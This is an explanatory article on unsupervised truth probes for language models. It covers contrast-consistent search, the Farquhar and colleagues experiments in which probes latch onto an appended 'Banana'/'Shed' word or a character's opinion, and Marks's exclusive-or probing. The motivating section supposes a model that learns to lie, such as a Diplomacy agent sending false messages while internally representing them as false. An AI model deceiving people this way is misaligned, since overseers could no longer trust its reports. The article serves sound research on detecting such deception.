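# Unsupervised truth probes that recover a character's opinion or an inserted word instead of the truth

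## How a truth probe is trained without labels

An unsupervised truth probe is a small classifier that is trained without correct answers and uses a language model's internal state to sort statements into true and false. Researchers want such probes because a model can give a wrong answer even when it has the right information. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) reported in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that these probes often pick up something other than truth, such as an irrelevant word at the end of the prompt or the stated opinion of a character named Alice.

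### Why look inside the model

A language model learns by predicting text, and people write a good deal that is false. The most likely continuation of a text is therefore not always the most truthful one, as the research group EleutherAI observes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, and a model that imitates its training data will repeat common misconceptions. Further training on human ratings does not fix this, because a rater who cannot check an answer will reward one that merely looks right. Burns and colleagues argued that scale alone would probably not fix it either, because the problem comes from the training objective and not from the model's ability. They also worried that a model might learn to lie, such as an agent trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by deceiving each other. The agent might send false messages while its activations still represented them as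 false.

Many researchers train probes on statements whose truth is already known. Varma (2024), in a talk with the same title as the DeepMind paper, gave the usual objection that labels are missing in the cases where the risk is higher, because it is easier to measure how well a strong system performs than to know why it behaves as it does. A more awkward problem is that a label records what some person believes. Farquhar and colleagues note that nobody has ground truth for what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows. A probe trained on human labels could learn a feature that means "a human would call this true", and the mistake would show up only on questions too hard for anyone to notice it.

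The general problem is called eliciting latent knowledge. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, describe it as the search for patterns in a model's activations that "robustly track the true state of the world" even when its output is false or misleading. Paul Christiano and co-authors posed the problem in 2021 and distinguished a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents, from a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still frames the problem in those terms. Whether a language model "knows" anything is contested, and Farquhar and colleagues use the word as shorthand for whatever in the weights produces consistently successful predictions.

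In 2025 Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, published *Unsupervised Elicitation*, which describes another label-free method. Its algorithm searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Training on those labels was competitive with training on human ones for spotting misconceptions, checking maths solutions and judging helpfulness. Unlike CCS, which doesn't use the model's outputs, the algorithm works from output probabilities. The main alternative to label-free methods, described in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), is to train on easy problems that people can label and hope that the result carries over to hard ones.

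### From a question to a pair of activations

While a model processes a text, it computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one) at every layer. GPT-J, one of the models in the 2022 paper, has 28 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A probe is a much smaller classifier that takes one of these vectors as input.

CCS is trained on questions with two possible answers. The researcher turns each question into a contrast pair, which is two texts with opposite answers. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes", written x⁺, and "Are cats mammals? No", written x⁻. One text is true and the other false, but training does not require a label for which is which. The answers can be any two that exclude each other, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review.

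The researcher feeds each half to the model separately and records the activation vector at the last token, φ(x⁺) or φ(x⁻). The choice of layer varies between studies. Burns and colleagues mostly used the last one. Farquhar and colleagues used layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Canavan and colleagues used whichever layer made CCS work best on an unmodified set of maths problems, a choice that depends on labels.

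The two vectors differ in the answer word, and they differ in that one text is true. Only the difference in truth is of any interest, but the answer word leaves a large mark on the activations. To remove it, Burns and colleagues average all the "Yes" vectors in the dataset and subtract that average, μ⁺, from each of them. They do the same for the "No" vectors with their own average, μ⁻:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

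They also rescale the vectors, which they consider less important.

A made-up example with one number per text shows the effect of this normalisation. Suppose that ending in "Yes" adds 5 and ending in "No" subtracts 5, while being true adds 1 and being false subtracts 1. The "Yes" and "No" texts then get 6 and −6 for the cats question, and 4 and −4 for "Are whales fish?". If half the questions in the data have "Yes" as the correct answer, the "Yes" texts average 5 and the "No" texts average −5. Subtracting these averages leaves +1 and −1 for cats and −1 and +1 for whales, so the numbers now depend only on whether each text is true.

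The arithmetic depends on that even split. If the right answer were always "Yes", the averages would be 6 and −6, and subtracting them would remove the truth signal as well as the effect of the wording. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets. A later forum post, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, showed that unbalanced data can make the method fail. This is a problem because someone with no labels cannot check whether the data is balanced.

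### Training the probe

The probe computes

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b)

The probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight from θ, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result represents the probability that x is true. The weights θ define a direction in the space of activations, and the boundary between "true" and "false" is a plane at right angles to it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) points out that the length of θ determines how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1.

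Ordinary training would now compare p(x) with the right answer. CCS instead scores each pair on two conditions that can be checked without one:

- consistency: (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))²
- confidence: min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would meet that condition but be useless, so the confidence term penalises any pair in which neither probability is close to zero. The loss is the sum of the two terms, averaged over all pairs.

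Suppose a half-trained probe gives the cats pair 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". The probabilities sum to 1.1, so the consistency term is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller of them is 0.2, so the confidence term is 0.04, and the loss for this pair is 0.05. Here it is beside some other possible outputs:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
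| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe that assigns probability 1 to cats being mammals and 0 to their not being mammals gets the same perfect score as one that assigns the reverse. The outputs (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8) should also score the same, since subtracting each value in one pair from 1 gives the other pair. They score differently because the confidence term rewards values near 0 but not values near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by taking the minimum over p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives both pairs a score of 0.02. They used this symmetrical version in all their experiments.

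Under the original formula, a probe that ignores its input and always outputs the same number can reach a loss of 0.20 at best, which makes that value a useful baseline. Fabien Roger, in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), found that trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on questions held back from training. The probes often rated both halves of a pair true, or both false. Their accuracy was still high because they were usually more confident about the half they got right. High accuracy therefore does not mean that a probe's outputs behave like consistent probabilities.

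Gradient descent finds θ and b by starting with random weights and adjusting them in small steps that lower the loss. Burns and colleagues did this from ten random starting points, or seeds, and kept the run with the lowest loss. Farquhar and colleagues used fifty seeds and reported every one to show how robust the method was. The seed can matter a great deal on some datasets. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS probes on Meta's Llama-2-7B, using 30 seeds for each of nine datasets. With activations taken at the answer word, accuracy on simple statements about cities was 99% whatever the seed. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points. On the causal-reasoning set COPA it averaged 59%, a little above the 50% expected from guessing.

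### Deciding which side means "true"

To answer a question, the trained probe averages what the two halves imply:

p̃ = ½ (p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻)))

For the cats pair with outputs 0.9 and 0.2, this gives ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, and a value above 0.5 counts as "Yes". But a probe that answers every question correctly has the same loss as one that answers every question incorrectly, so a value above 0.5 could equally mean "No" throughout, and someone has to choose between the two readings.

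Burns and colleagues tried both readings against the correct answers to the test questions and kept the more accurate one. Farquhar and colleagues did much the same and called the step "truth-disambiguation", and Canavan and colleagues did so in 2026 with a slightly different accuracy measure. The evaluation therefore uses labels to choose between the two readings, although the training uses none. An appendix to the 2022 paper describes a way to choose without labels. If the probe puts statements A and B on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so "A and B" must be false and "A or B" must be true. The side where the probe puts "A and B" is then the false side. This works only if the model can also handle the compound statement, and Burns and colleagues did not use it for their reported scores.

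If labels are used to choose a probe's sign, no probe can score below 50%, because one that gets 30% of questions right is flipped to get 70% right. Roger found that untrained probes with random weights averaged about 75% on some easy datasets, and concluded that the proper baseline is a random probe rather than a coin toss. Burns replied beneath the post that a rise from 75% to 95% still cuts errors fivefold, and doubted that random probes would do so well for most models and datasets. Both points seem fair. The DeepMind experiments and those of Canavan and colleagues include a random probe as a baseline.

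### Simpler probes, and a ceiling

Other label-free probes use the contrast pairs without the CCS loss. They start from the difference between the two normalised vectors of each pair, φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻), which is +2 for cats and −2 for whales in the made-up example. K-means clustering, which Farquhar and colleagues tried, sorts these difference vectors into two groups so that each vector lies close to the centre of its own group. The principal-component probe finds the direction along which the differences vary most and splits them at zero. With either method, someone must still choose which group means "true".

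In this literature, the salience of a direction is how much the differences vary along it. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) defines a salient feature as a direction with high variance in the data, which here are the difference vectors. To measure salience, one projects every difference onto the direction and takes the variance of the resulting numbers. For example, a direction that gives +2 and −2 in equal shares has a variance of 4, so it is less salient than one that gives +3 and −3 in equal shares, which has a variance of 9. The principal-component probe returns the most salient direction by construction, whatever that direction encodes.

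Burns and colleagues saw a weakness in using variance as a criterion, because it depends partly on arbitrary scaling. A network could shrink its activations along some direction and enlarge them again at the next layer without changing its behavior. They therefore also tried a "bimodal salience search", which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clumps, regardless of the absolute distance between them.

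To estimate the highest accuracy a linear probe could reach, researchers train a logistic regression, also a linear classifier, on the correct labels, using both halves of the pair concatenated as input. Even with labels, it can be unclear what a probe measures. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), if the truth always matches the answer the model is supposed to give in the training examples, only test cases where the two differ can show which one the probe tracks.

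### What Burns and colleagues reported in 2022

Burns and colleagues first tested the method on six models, the largest with 11 billion parameters, and ten datasets of sentiment, topic, inference, story-completion and general questions. They drew 1,000 examples from nearly every dataset and phrased each question in about nine ways. They compared the results with the models' "zero-shot" answers, meaning whichever answer the model gave the higher probability, and with a calibrated version that shifts the threshold until the answers split evenly. The averages below leave out T0, which had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

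| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Spread across wordings (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| Principal-component probe | 70.1 | 4.1 |
| Bimodal salience search | 70.2 | 3.7 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7 | 2.4 |

CCS beat the calibrated answers by four points on average, and its accuracy varied about half as much with the wording. This was remarkable at the time because CCS used no labels and had no access to the outputs. The margin differed between models. On RoBERTa, CCS did two points worse than the calibrated answers, and more than half of the average gain came from T5, where CCS scored 71.5% against 58.8%. The principal-component probe, which ignores the consistency condition, came within about one point of CCS.

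Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting a string of absurdly wrong answers before each question (the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, the square root of banana is 42). This had little effect on most models. In UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with extra training in question answering, calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Two details weaken the evidence that the probe kept tracking the truth while the output became less accurate. The models behaved much the same when the added answers were correct, so the prefix may simply have confused them. The CCS result also came from activations in the first half of the network, the encoder. With activations from the second half, the decoder, CCS accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%.

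The probes also worked on tasks they weren't trained on, which was better evidence that they had found something general. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same data. A handful of contrast pairs was often enough to train a probe, and occasionally a single pair was. Burns and colleagues took this and the success of the principal-component probe as signs that truth is a salient feature inside language models.

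"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" describes three limits of CCS. The method needs a model that can judge whether a text is true and that does so while processing it, but it was unclear when that holds. It had not been tested on a model that was lying. In practice, it only finds a direction that happens to classify well.

Inferring the model's knowledge from such a direction required assuming that truth satisfies consistency conditions which few other features in a model are likely to satisfy. If so, a probe with a low loss has found either truth or one of a few other features, and Burns expected a little extra information to be enough to identify which. The 2022 tests could not show how many other features satisfy the conditions, because nobody had deliberately added one to the data. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach the minimum loss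 by dividing the questions into any two groups, however arbitrary, and then wrote prompts to test which divisions the probes would learn.

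## Random words appended to the prompt

The proof needs only the loss formula. Sort the questions into two groups in any way at all, and let h(q) be 1 for every question in one group and 0 for every question in the other. The groups might be the questions with the answer "Yes" and those with the answer "No", but they might equally be the questions that someone typed on a Tuesday and all the rest. Now take a probe with these outputs for each pair:

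p(x⁺) = h(q)  and  p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

Putting them into the formulas gives

- consistency: (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0
- confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, since h is either 0 or 1
- averaged answer: ½ (h + 1 − (1 − h)) = h

Farquhar and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that for every possible labelling of the questions, there is a probe that reproduces that labelling with zero loss. A set of 1,000 questions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings, and the probe for the correct one has no lower loss than the probe for any other.

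A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, and Theorem 2 covers probes with less extreme outputs. Any probe can be made to follow any labelling by subtracting both of its outputs from 1 wherever its answer disagrees with the labelling, and leaving the rest unchanged. The altered probe has exactly the same symmetrical loss as the original. For example, the cats pair with outputs 0.9 and 0.2 would become 0.1 and 0.8, which flips the averaged answer from 0.85 to 0.15 but leaves the loss at 0.02. This works only with the symmetrical loss.

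Both theorems are about functions that can assign any number to any text. A CCS probe is linear, so it can follow a labelling on new questions only if some direction in the activations separates the texts that way. The Tuesday labelling presumably leaves no trace in the activations, so no linear probe could follow it beyond the questions used in training. Even where a suitable direction exists, gradient descent might find a different one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. In a post that accompanied the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues add that the burden of proof should fall on those who claim that linear probes find knowledge, since nobody had shown that the probes should find knowledge and not many other things as well.

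That seems right, though incomplete. The theorems remove the argument that a low loss is itself a sign of truth. Whether CCS works then depends on which features a model's activations contain and which of them training tends to find, and only experiments can determine that.

### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues began by varying something that the activations were bound to contain, the word at the end of the prompt. For each IMDb film review, they wrote a pair of plain prompts that gave the review and then stated its sentiment, as "positive" in one and "negative" in the other. They split the reviews at random into two equal groups and added a full stop and a word to both prompts in every pair, using "Banana" for one group and "Shed" for the other. One pair might therefore end "the sentiment of this example is positive. Banana" and "the sentiment of this example is negative. Banana".

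CCS (with 50 seeds), principal-component and k-means probes were trained on layer 30 of Chinchilla-70B. Ground-truth accuracy measures how often a probe's answer matches the sentiment of the review, and word accuracy measures how often it separates "Banana" from "Shed". Because the words are unrelated to the reviews, a perfect detector of the word gets about 50% on sentiment.

On the unmodified prompts, every label-free method classified the reviews well, much as in the 2022 results. Adding the words reduced ground-truth accuracy to 50%. The principal-component and k-means probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. The CCS probes fell into two clusters, and many seeds produced probes that identified the word with 100% accuracy. The probes that did not detect the word apparently did not detect the sentiment either, since ground-truth accuracy was at chance.

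The sentiment was still present in the activations. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the data along its three main directions of variation, the points formed two obvious groups by word and less distinct groups by sentiment, so a probe could have used either feature.

Appending a random word is a heavy-handed test, and it is harsher than it first looks because it also moves the position where the researchers take their measurement. The last token belongs to the answer, "positive" or "negative", in the plain prompt, but to "Banana" or "Shed" in the modified one. Information about the review and the answer has to reach that position from earlier in the text, while the inserted word is already there. The experiment does not separate the effect of the distractor from the effect of measuring at a less suitable token.

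Farquhar and colleagues concede that no real dataset would contain such a feature, and they expect that better unsupervised methods could avoid distractors this trivial. They worry about patterns that nobody notices, such as every question in a dataset happening to begin with either "What" or "Why". Someone with labels would soon see that a probe was tracking the first word. Without labels, this may be impossible to detect, because the probe would be confident and consistent on every pair.

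### Other questions and other models

The result held in some settings and weakened in others. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and on DBpedia, where the model has to choose which of two topics fits a text. Chinchilla showed roughly the same pattern on BoolQ as on the film reviews, but the drop in accuracy is less informative there because accuracy was not high even with the plain prompt.

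On DBpedia, by contrast, the greatest variation in the activations followed the correct choice, and the difference between "Banana" and "Shed" came second. The principal-component and k-means probes therefore predicted the correct choice well despite the added words. CCS recovered the correct choice with some seeds and the inserted word with others, and a user without labels would have no obvious way to tell which seeds had gone wrong.

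The other two models come from the T5 family. T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also studied, behaved like Chinchilla on the reviews and on BoolQ, but with lower accuracy throughout. On DBpedia, every label-free method scored near chance. Logistic regression with labels could still solve the task, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the information was in the activations but not salient enough for the other methods. I am a little cautious about that inference because they scored logistic regression on its training data, and a classifier with thousands of weights can partly memorise the labels.

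T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions, was more resistant to the random words. Its label-free probes could often still recover the right answer, though some CCS seeds again recovered the inserted word. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning "hardens the activations". The comparison is fairly clean because the two models share an architecture and a starting point, but it is only one comparison, and it doesn't show which part of the extra training made the difference.

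### How can the same word separate the two halves?

Sam Marks, who had recently co-written a study of how language models represent true and false statements, was puzzled by the CCS result and said so in a comment on the accompanying post. Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" would give 1 to both halves of a "Banana" pair and 0 to both halves of a "Shed" pair. The two probabilities would then sum to 2 or 0 instead of 1, which makes the consistency term 1, its worst possible value. Training should therefore not have produced such a probe.

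Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, replied that the probe gives a high probability to "positive. Banana" and a low one to "negative. Banana", and does the reverse for "Shed", so it does not detect the word alone. Theorem 1 already describes this behaviour, but it does not explain why normalisation, which is meant to remove the difference between "positive" and "negative", fails to prevent it.

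Let L be +1 if the text ends with the answer "positive" and −1 if it ends with "negative". Let W be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let A be +1 if the correct answer is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative". The table below shows the four kinds of pair, and each cell gives the value for x⁺ followed by the value for x⁻.

| Added word | Correct answer | L | W | L·W | L·A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
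| Banana | positive | +1, −1 | +1, +1 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| Banana | negative | +1, −1 | +1, +1 | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Shed | positive | +1, −1 | −1, −1 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Shed | negative | +1, −1 | −1, −1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |

If the four kinds of pair are equally common, L averages +1 over the x⁺ texts and −1 over the x⁻ texts, so normalisation makes it zero everywhere. The other three columns already average zero over both sets of texts, so they do not change.

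W survives, but it has the same value in both halves of a pair, so it does not help lower the loss. L·W has opposite values in the two halves of every pair, which does lower the loss. A probe that follows L·W closely outputs nearly 1 and 0 for a "Banana" pair and nearly 0 and 1 for a "Shed" pair. The averaged answer is then close to 1 for "Banana" and close to 0 for "Shed", regardless of the review's content.

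L·A also has opposite values in the two halves, and L·A is truth. A text is true when the answer it states matches the correct one, so the feature that CCS is meant to find is itself a product with the answer word. Shah pointed out that this makes the problem awkward to repair. Normalising away every product that involves L would remove truth along with the distractor. (Normalising the "Banana" and "Shed" texts separately would remove L·W and keep L·A, which is roughly the repair that Laurito and colleagues attempted.)

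Laurito and colleagues also derive a general expression for the difference between the two halves of a pair, assuming that a model represents the combination of two features along a separate direction. The difference has four parts, which come from the answer word, truth, and the combination of each with the distractor. Subtracting the averages removes the part that comes from the answer word alone but leaves the other three, and a probe can reach a low loss with any of them.

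The last part, L·A·W in the notation above, may explain the CCS seeds that found neither the word nor the sentiment. A probe that followed L·A·W would give the averaged answer A·W, which agrees with the word on positive reviews and disagrees with it on negative ones. The probe would therefore score about 50% on both measures and appear to have learned nothing. Whether any seed did this is unknown.

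### Whether a linear probe can see a product

The explanation is still incomplete, because a linear probe cannot multiply L by W. Suppose the activations contained L and W as two separate directions and nothing else. The four possible endings would then be the corners of a square, with L on the horizontal axis and W on the vertical. L·W is +1 at two diagonally opposite corners and −1 at the other two, so no straight line can separate the two pairs. A line can classify at most three of the four corners correctly, or 75%.

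Logicians call this combination the exclusive-or. It is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, and with values of +1 and −1 it equals the product, apart from its sign. "Both" and "at least one" are easier for a linear probe because a single line can separate one corner of the square from the other three. A linear probe can compute the exclusive-or only if the activations have an additional direction that represents it.

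The banana experiment is itself evidence that something of the kind was there. Take the average activation for each of the four endings. Four vectors can always be written as

c₀ + c₁L + c₂W + c₃L·W

for some fixed vectors c₀ to c₃. The difference between the two halves of a pair is then 2c₁ + 2c₃W, and normalisation removes 2c₁. If the differences that remain fall into two groups by word, as they did for the principal-component and k-means probes, c₃ cannot be zero. Marks said from the start that those probes puzzled him less than CCS, because any slight departure from a purely additive encoding of the word could produce their results.

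CCS can follow the word only if c₃ is nonzero and some direction shows the product without the much larger effect of the word itself. Imagine one number per text again, and suppose that "Banana" adds 10 after "positive" but only 9 after "negative", while "Shed" subtracts 10 and 9. The differences are +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", so a probe that uses differences can separate the words. A CCS probe on that number would fail, because both halves of a "Banana" pair have large positive values and both halves of a "Shed" pair have large negative ones. In many of 50 runs on Chinchilla, CCS found a direction that shows the product without this larger effect.

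Marks asked whether anyone had seen such a product. The paper's plots color points by truth and by added word, which does not reveal one. Shah answered that the team had made other plots that did show one, though he did not remember whether they came from the banana test or another distractor experiment. He also conjectured more generally that models often represent the exclusive-or of two features as its own direction, but he called this speculation and did not expect it to hold for every pair of features.

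### Marks's tests on LLaMA-2-13B

Marks thought the general claim was implausible and set out to refute it. In January 2024 he reported that his experiments supported Shah's view.

He used LLaMA-2-13B, an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. The data were simple statements about cities, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and negated ones, such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States". He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, so the texts varied in whether they began with "Alice", whether they contained "not", and whether they were true. He recorded the layer 14 activations at the final full stop, trained supervised linear probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%.

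Marks cared most about the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not", which is true of a plain statement by Alice and of a negated statement by Bob. It is hard to see why a model would compute this, but a linear probe could read it with nearly perfect accuracy. Marks then repeated the CCS normalisation, subtracting the averages of the negated and plain statements separately. This made "not" unreadable, as intended, but the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not" stayed readable, as did the exclusive-or of "not" and truth.

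In one of several variations, he moved the names to the end of the statement and took the activation there. In another, he used random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", a setup close to the original experiment. Each time he found a perfect or nearly perfect probe for the exclusive-or. These results show that the model represents the combination only in the weak sense that a probe can extract it, and they are not evidence that the model uses it.

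As a control, Marks shuffled the numbers within the model's weights, which destroys what it learned in training but keeps many of the network's statistical properties. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", since even a scrambled model always gives the same token the same starting vector. On the exclusive-or, the probe did no better than the 75% achievable without a separate direction for it. Training must therefore contribute something to how the model represents the exclusive-or, beyond what a large network of this shape provides.

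When readers asked why some of the probes in the control scored well below 50%, Marks attributed it to the small dataset. If half the statements about India are true, and by chance more of the true ones than the false ones end up in the training set, then the test set must have more of the false ones. A probe that associates "India" with truth will then do worse than chance. As a check, he reran the test with 10,000 random texts.

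The exclusive-or direction also accounted for little of the variance. In Marks's data, "not" appeared along the first principal component and "Alice" along the third, while their combination became visible only from about the sixth onwards. This is consistent with the explanation of the banana result, where the combination dominated, because Marks looked at whole activations, while the label-free probes look at the differences between the two halves of a pair. Pairing cancels W and A, and normalisation removes L. Only products with L remain, and one that accounts for little of the variance in whole activations can still account for the most among them.

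Other people had less success. One commenter tried to repeat the test with the "Alice" and "Bob" prefixes on Amazon product reviews, using an unnamed internal model and 100,000 examples. Probes for the prefix and for the sentiment each scored above 90%, but probes for the exclusive-or of the two never exceeded 75% at any layer. The commenter expressed low confidence in the result. Another commenter reported that in Pythia-70m, a very small model, probes exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one particular point in training.

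These failures limit the general conjecture more than they limit the account of the banana experiment. "Positive", "negative", "Banana" and "Shed" are single words at or near the end of the text, so a model can easily register them. The sentiment of a review is vaguer and may combine less cleanly with other properties. Model size could also matter.

### If products are everywhere, why do probes ever transfer?

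Marks had a good reason for his initial disbelief. Suppose someone trains a probe with labels to detect A, using only data in which an unrelated feature B is +1. On that data, A and A·B are identical. If both have their own direction and vary equally, the probe will put equal weight on each. When the probe is tested on data where B is −1, the A·B part changes sign and cancels the A part exactly, so accuracy falls to 50%. If this happened generally, almost any change in subject or style would ruin a probe, but in practice probes often survive such changes. A truth probe that Marks trained on the "Alice:" statements worked well on the "Bob:" statements, though one trained on plain statements transferred much less well to negated ones.

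A probe trained where B is fixed probably still works when B changes because basic features vary more than their combinations. Suppose A has size 1 in the activations and A·B has size ½. A probe trained where B is +1 weights the two directions in proportion to their sizes, so its score is 1 + ¼ = 1.25 for one class and −1.25 for the other. Where B is −1, the scores are ±0.75, which are closer to the boundary but still on the right side. Shah made this argument in words, and the small variance that Marks measured for the exclusive-or is consistent with it.

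Shah also predicted how normalisation would affect a labelled probe trained to tell "true" from "false" using only texts that end in "banana", then tested on texts that end in "shed". Without normalisation, he expected high accuracy, because the direction for the answer word is more prominent than the one for the product. If normalisation had already removed the answer word's direction, the probe could learn only the product, and he expected it to be wrong almost every time on "shed". He also guessed that without normalisation, CCS would have simply detected the answer word in nearly all of the DeepMind experiments. On this view, CCS needs normalisation to work, but normalisation also exposes it to distractors.

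Polarity, which is whether a statement is affirmative or negated, has since become the usual example of a product with truth. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) measures this product in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, by writing true and false versions of each fact in both affirmative and negated form. The difference between true and false gives one truth direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones. Adding the two gives a general truth direction, and subtracting them gives the product of truth and polarity. The same subtraction would isolate L·W in the banana data if one compared "positive" with "negative" separately for each added word.

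### Where the products come from

Shah's explanation was that exclusive-or directions are useful. If a network has directions for two features and for their exclusive-or, later layers can compute any logical function of the two features with a weighted sum. He thought this might be especially useful when a statement precedes "Yes" or "No", since the truth of the whole then depends on whether the answer matches the statement.

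Marks objected that a model can't have room for every possible combination. Three features have four exclusive-ors, counting the one that combines all three, and N features have about 2ᴺ. Shah replied that combinations of three or more features are probably much less useful, so training would do little to produce them. But as Marks pointed out, the combination of "Alice" and "not" also looked useless, so usefulness alone can't explain why it was there. A network would have to compute many pairs indiscriminately but not larger groups. Another commenter suggested a reason for computing pairs indiscriminately, though not for stopping at pairs. Early layers run before the network has worked out what the task requires, so it may help to compute many combinations that later layers can use if they turn out to matter.

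In the explanation Marks found most plausible, the model need not compute the exclusive-or directly, because a probe can build it from the two features and their conjunction. A model has reason to track many specific conjunctions, such as "first name Michael" and "last name Jordan", which together identify a famous person. "Alice" and "not" have no such meaning together, but many useful features might each correlate slightly with their conjunction, and a probe could add up those weak signals. Marks was not very happy with this explanation either, because his probes were almost perfect, which would require either a great many weak signals or a few surprisingly clean ones.

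A simpler explanation in the same discussion is interference. If some of the same components help to compute both features, the vector for "Alice" will differ slightly when "not" is also present. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a probe can detect a small but regular difference. Fabien Roger ran a quick simulation that partly supports explanations like this, in which the exclusive-or becomes readable by accident. He passed artificial features through ten random layers and found that the exclusive-or became readable only if the input contained many redundant copies of each feature. He thought real models have redundancy, though perhaps not enough. This could also fit the finding that the exclusive-or was not readable in the shuffled LLaMA.

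Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, gives the most worked-out version. He trained a small network with 100 on-or-off inputs, three of them on at a time, to compute "both" for every pair of inputs. It had 1,000 neurons for almost 5,000 pairs, so the neurons had to share the work. The network settled on a simple scheme in which each neuron gives each input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any two inputs there are then four types of neuron, according to the signs of the two weights. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a small constant, here 0.05, and outputs zero if the total is negative. Ignoring the other 98 inputs, the outputs are:

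| Inputs | Both weights positive | Only the first positive | Only the second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two middle columns, subtracting twice the last one and multiplying by 20/3 gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is the exclusive-or. Nobody trained the network to compute this, but it is a side effect of a circuit built for "both", because the four types of neuron respond differently enough that a weighted sum can produce any logical function of the two inputs.

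Newgas uses the same figures to explain why ordinary probes still transfer. By the weights he gives, reading the exclusive-or takes a weight vector about 2.4 times as long as the one for a single input. Most training methods penalise large weights, so they favour the basic feature. This argument applies to ordinary labelled probes, but it explains little about CCS in the banana experiment, where Farquhar and colleagues used no such penalty and normalisation had already removed the basic feature that would have competed with the product.

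It is unclear how far this result carries over to language models, because Newgas worked with clean, independent inputs and his calculation treats everything else in the network as noise. He also found a similar pattern when the first layer keeps its random starting weights, which is hard to reconcile with Marks's failure to read the exclusive-or from a shuffled LLaMA. Roger's simulation suggests that the amount of redundancy may explain the difference, but no one in these exchanges tested that on a real model. If the side-effect account is broadly correct, a distractor need not be useful to the model. A word that appears in half the prompts, and that the model represents along with the answer, would be enough to create a product for CCS to find.

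## A character's opinion, stated and unstated

In their second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the random word with the view of a fictional character named Alice, because many real texts contain somebody's opinion but few end in "Banana". They kept the film reviews and again used Chinchilla-70B for the main results.

### Alice the film expert

The modified prompt begins with statements that Alice is an expert at classifying the sentiment of film reviews, that everyone agrees with her and that "they always copy her answers". The review comes next, followed by her opinion, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". After the question "What do you think?", the prompt ends with "I think it is positive" in one half of the contrast pair and "I think it is negative" in the other.

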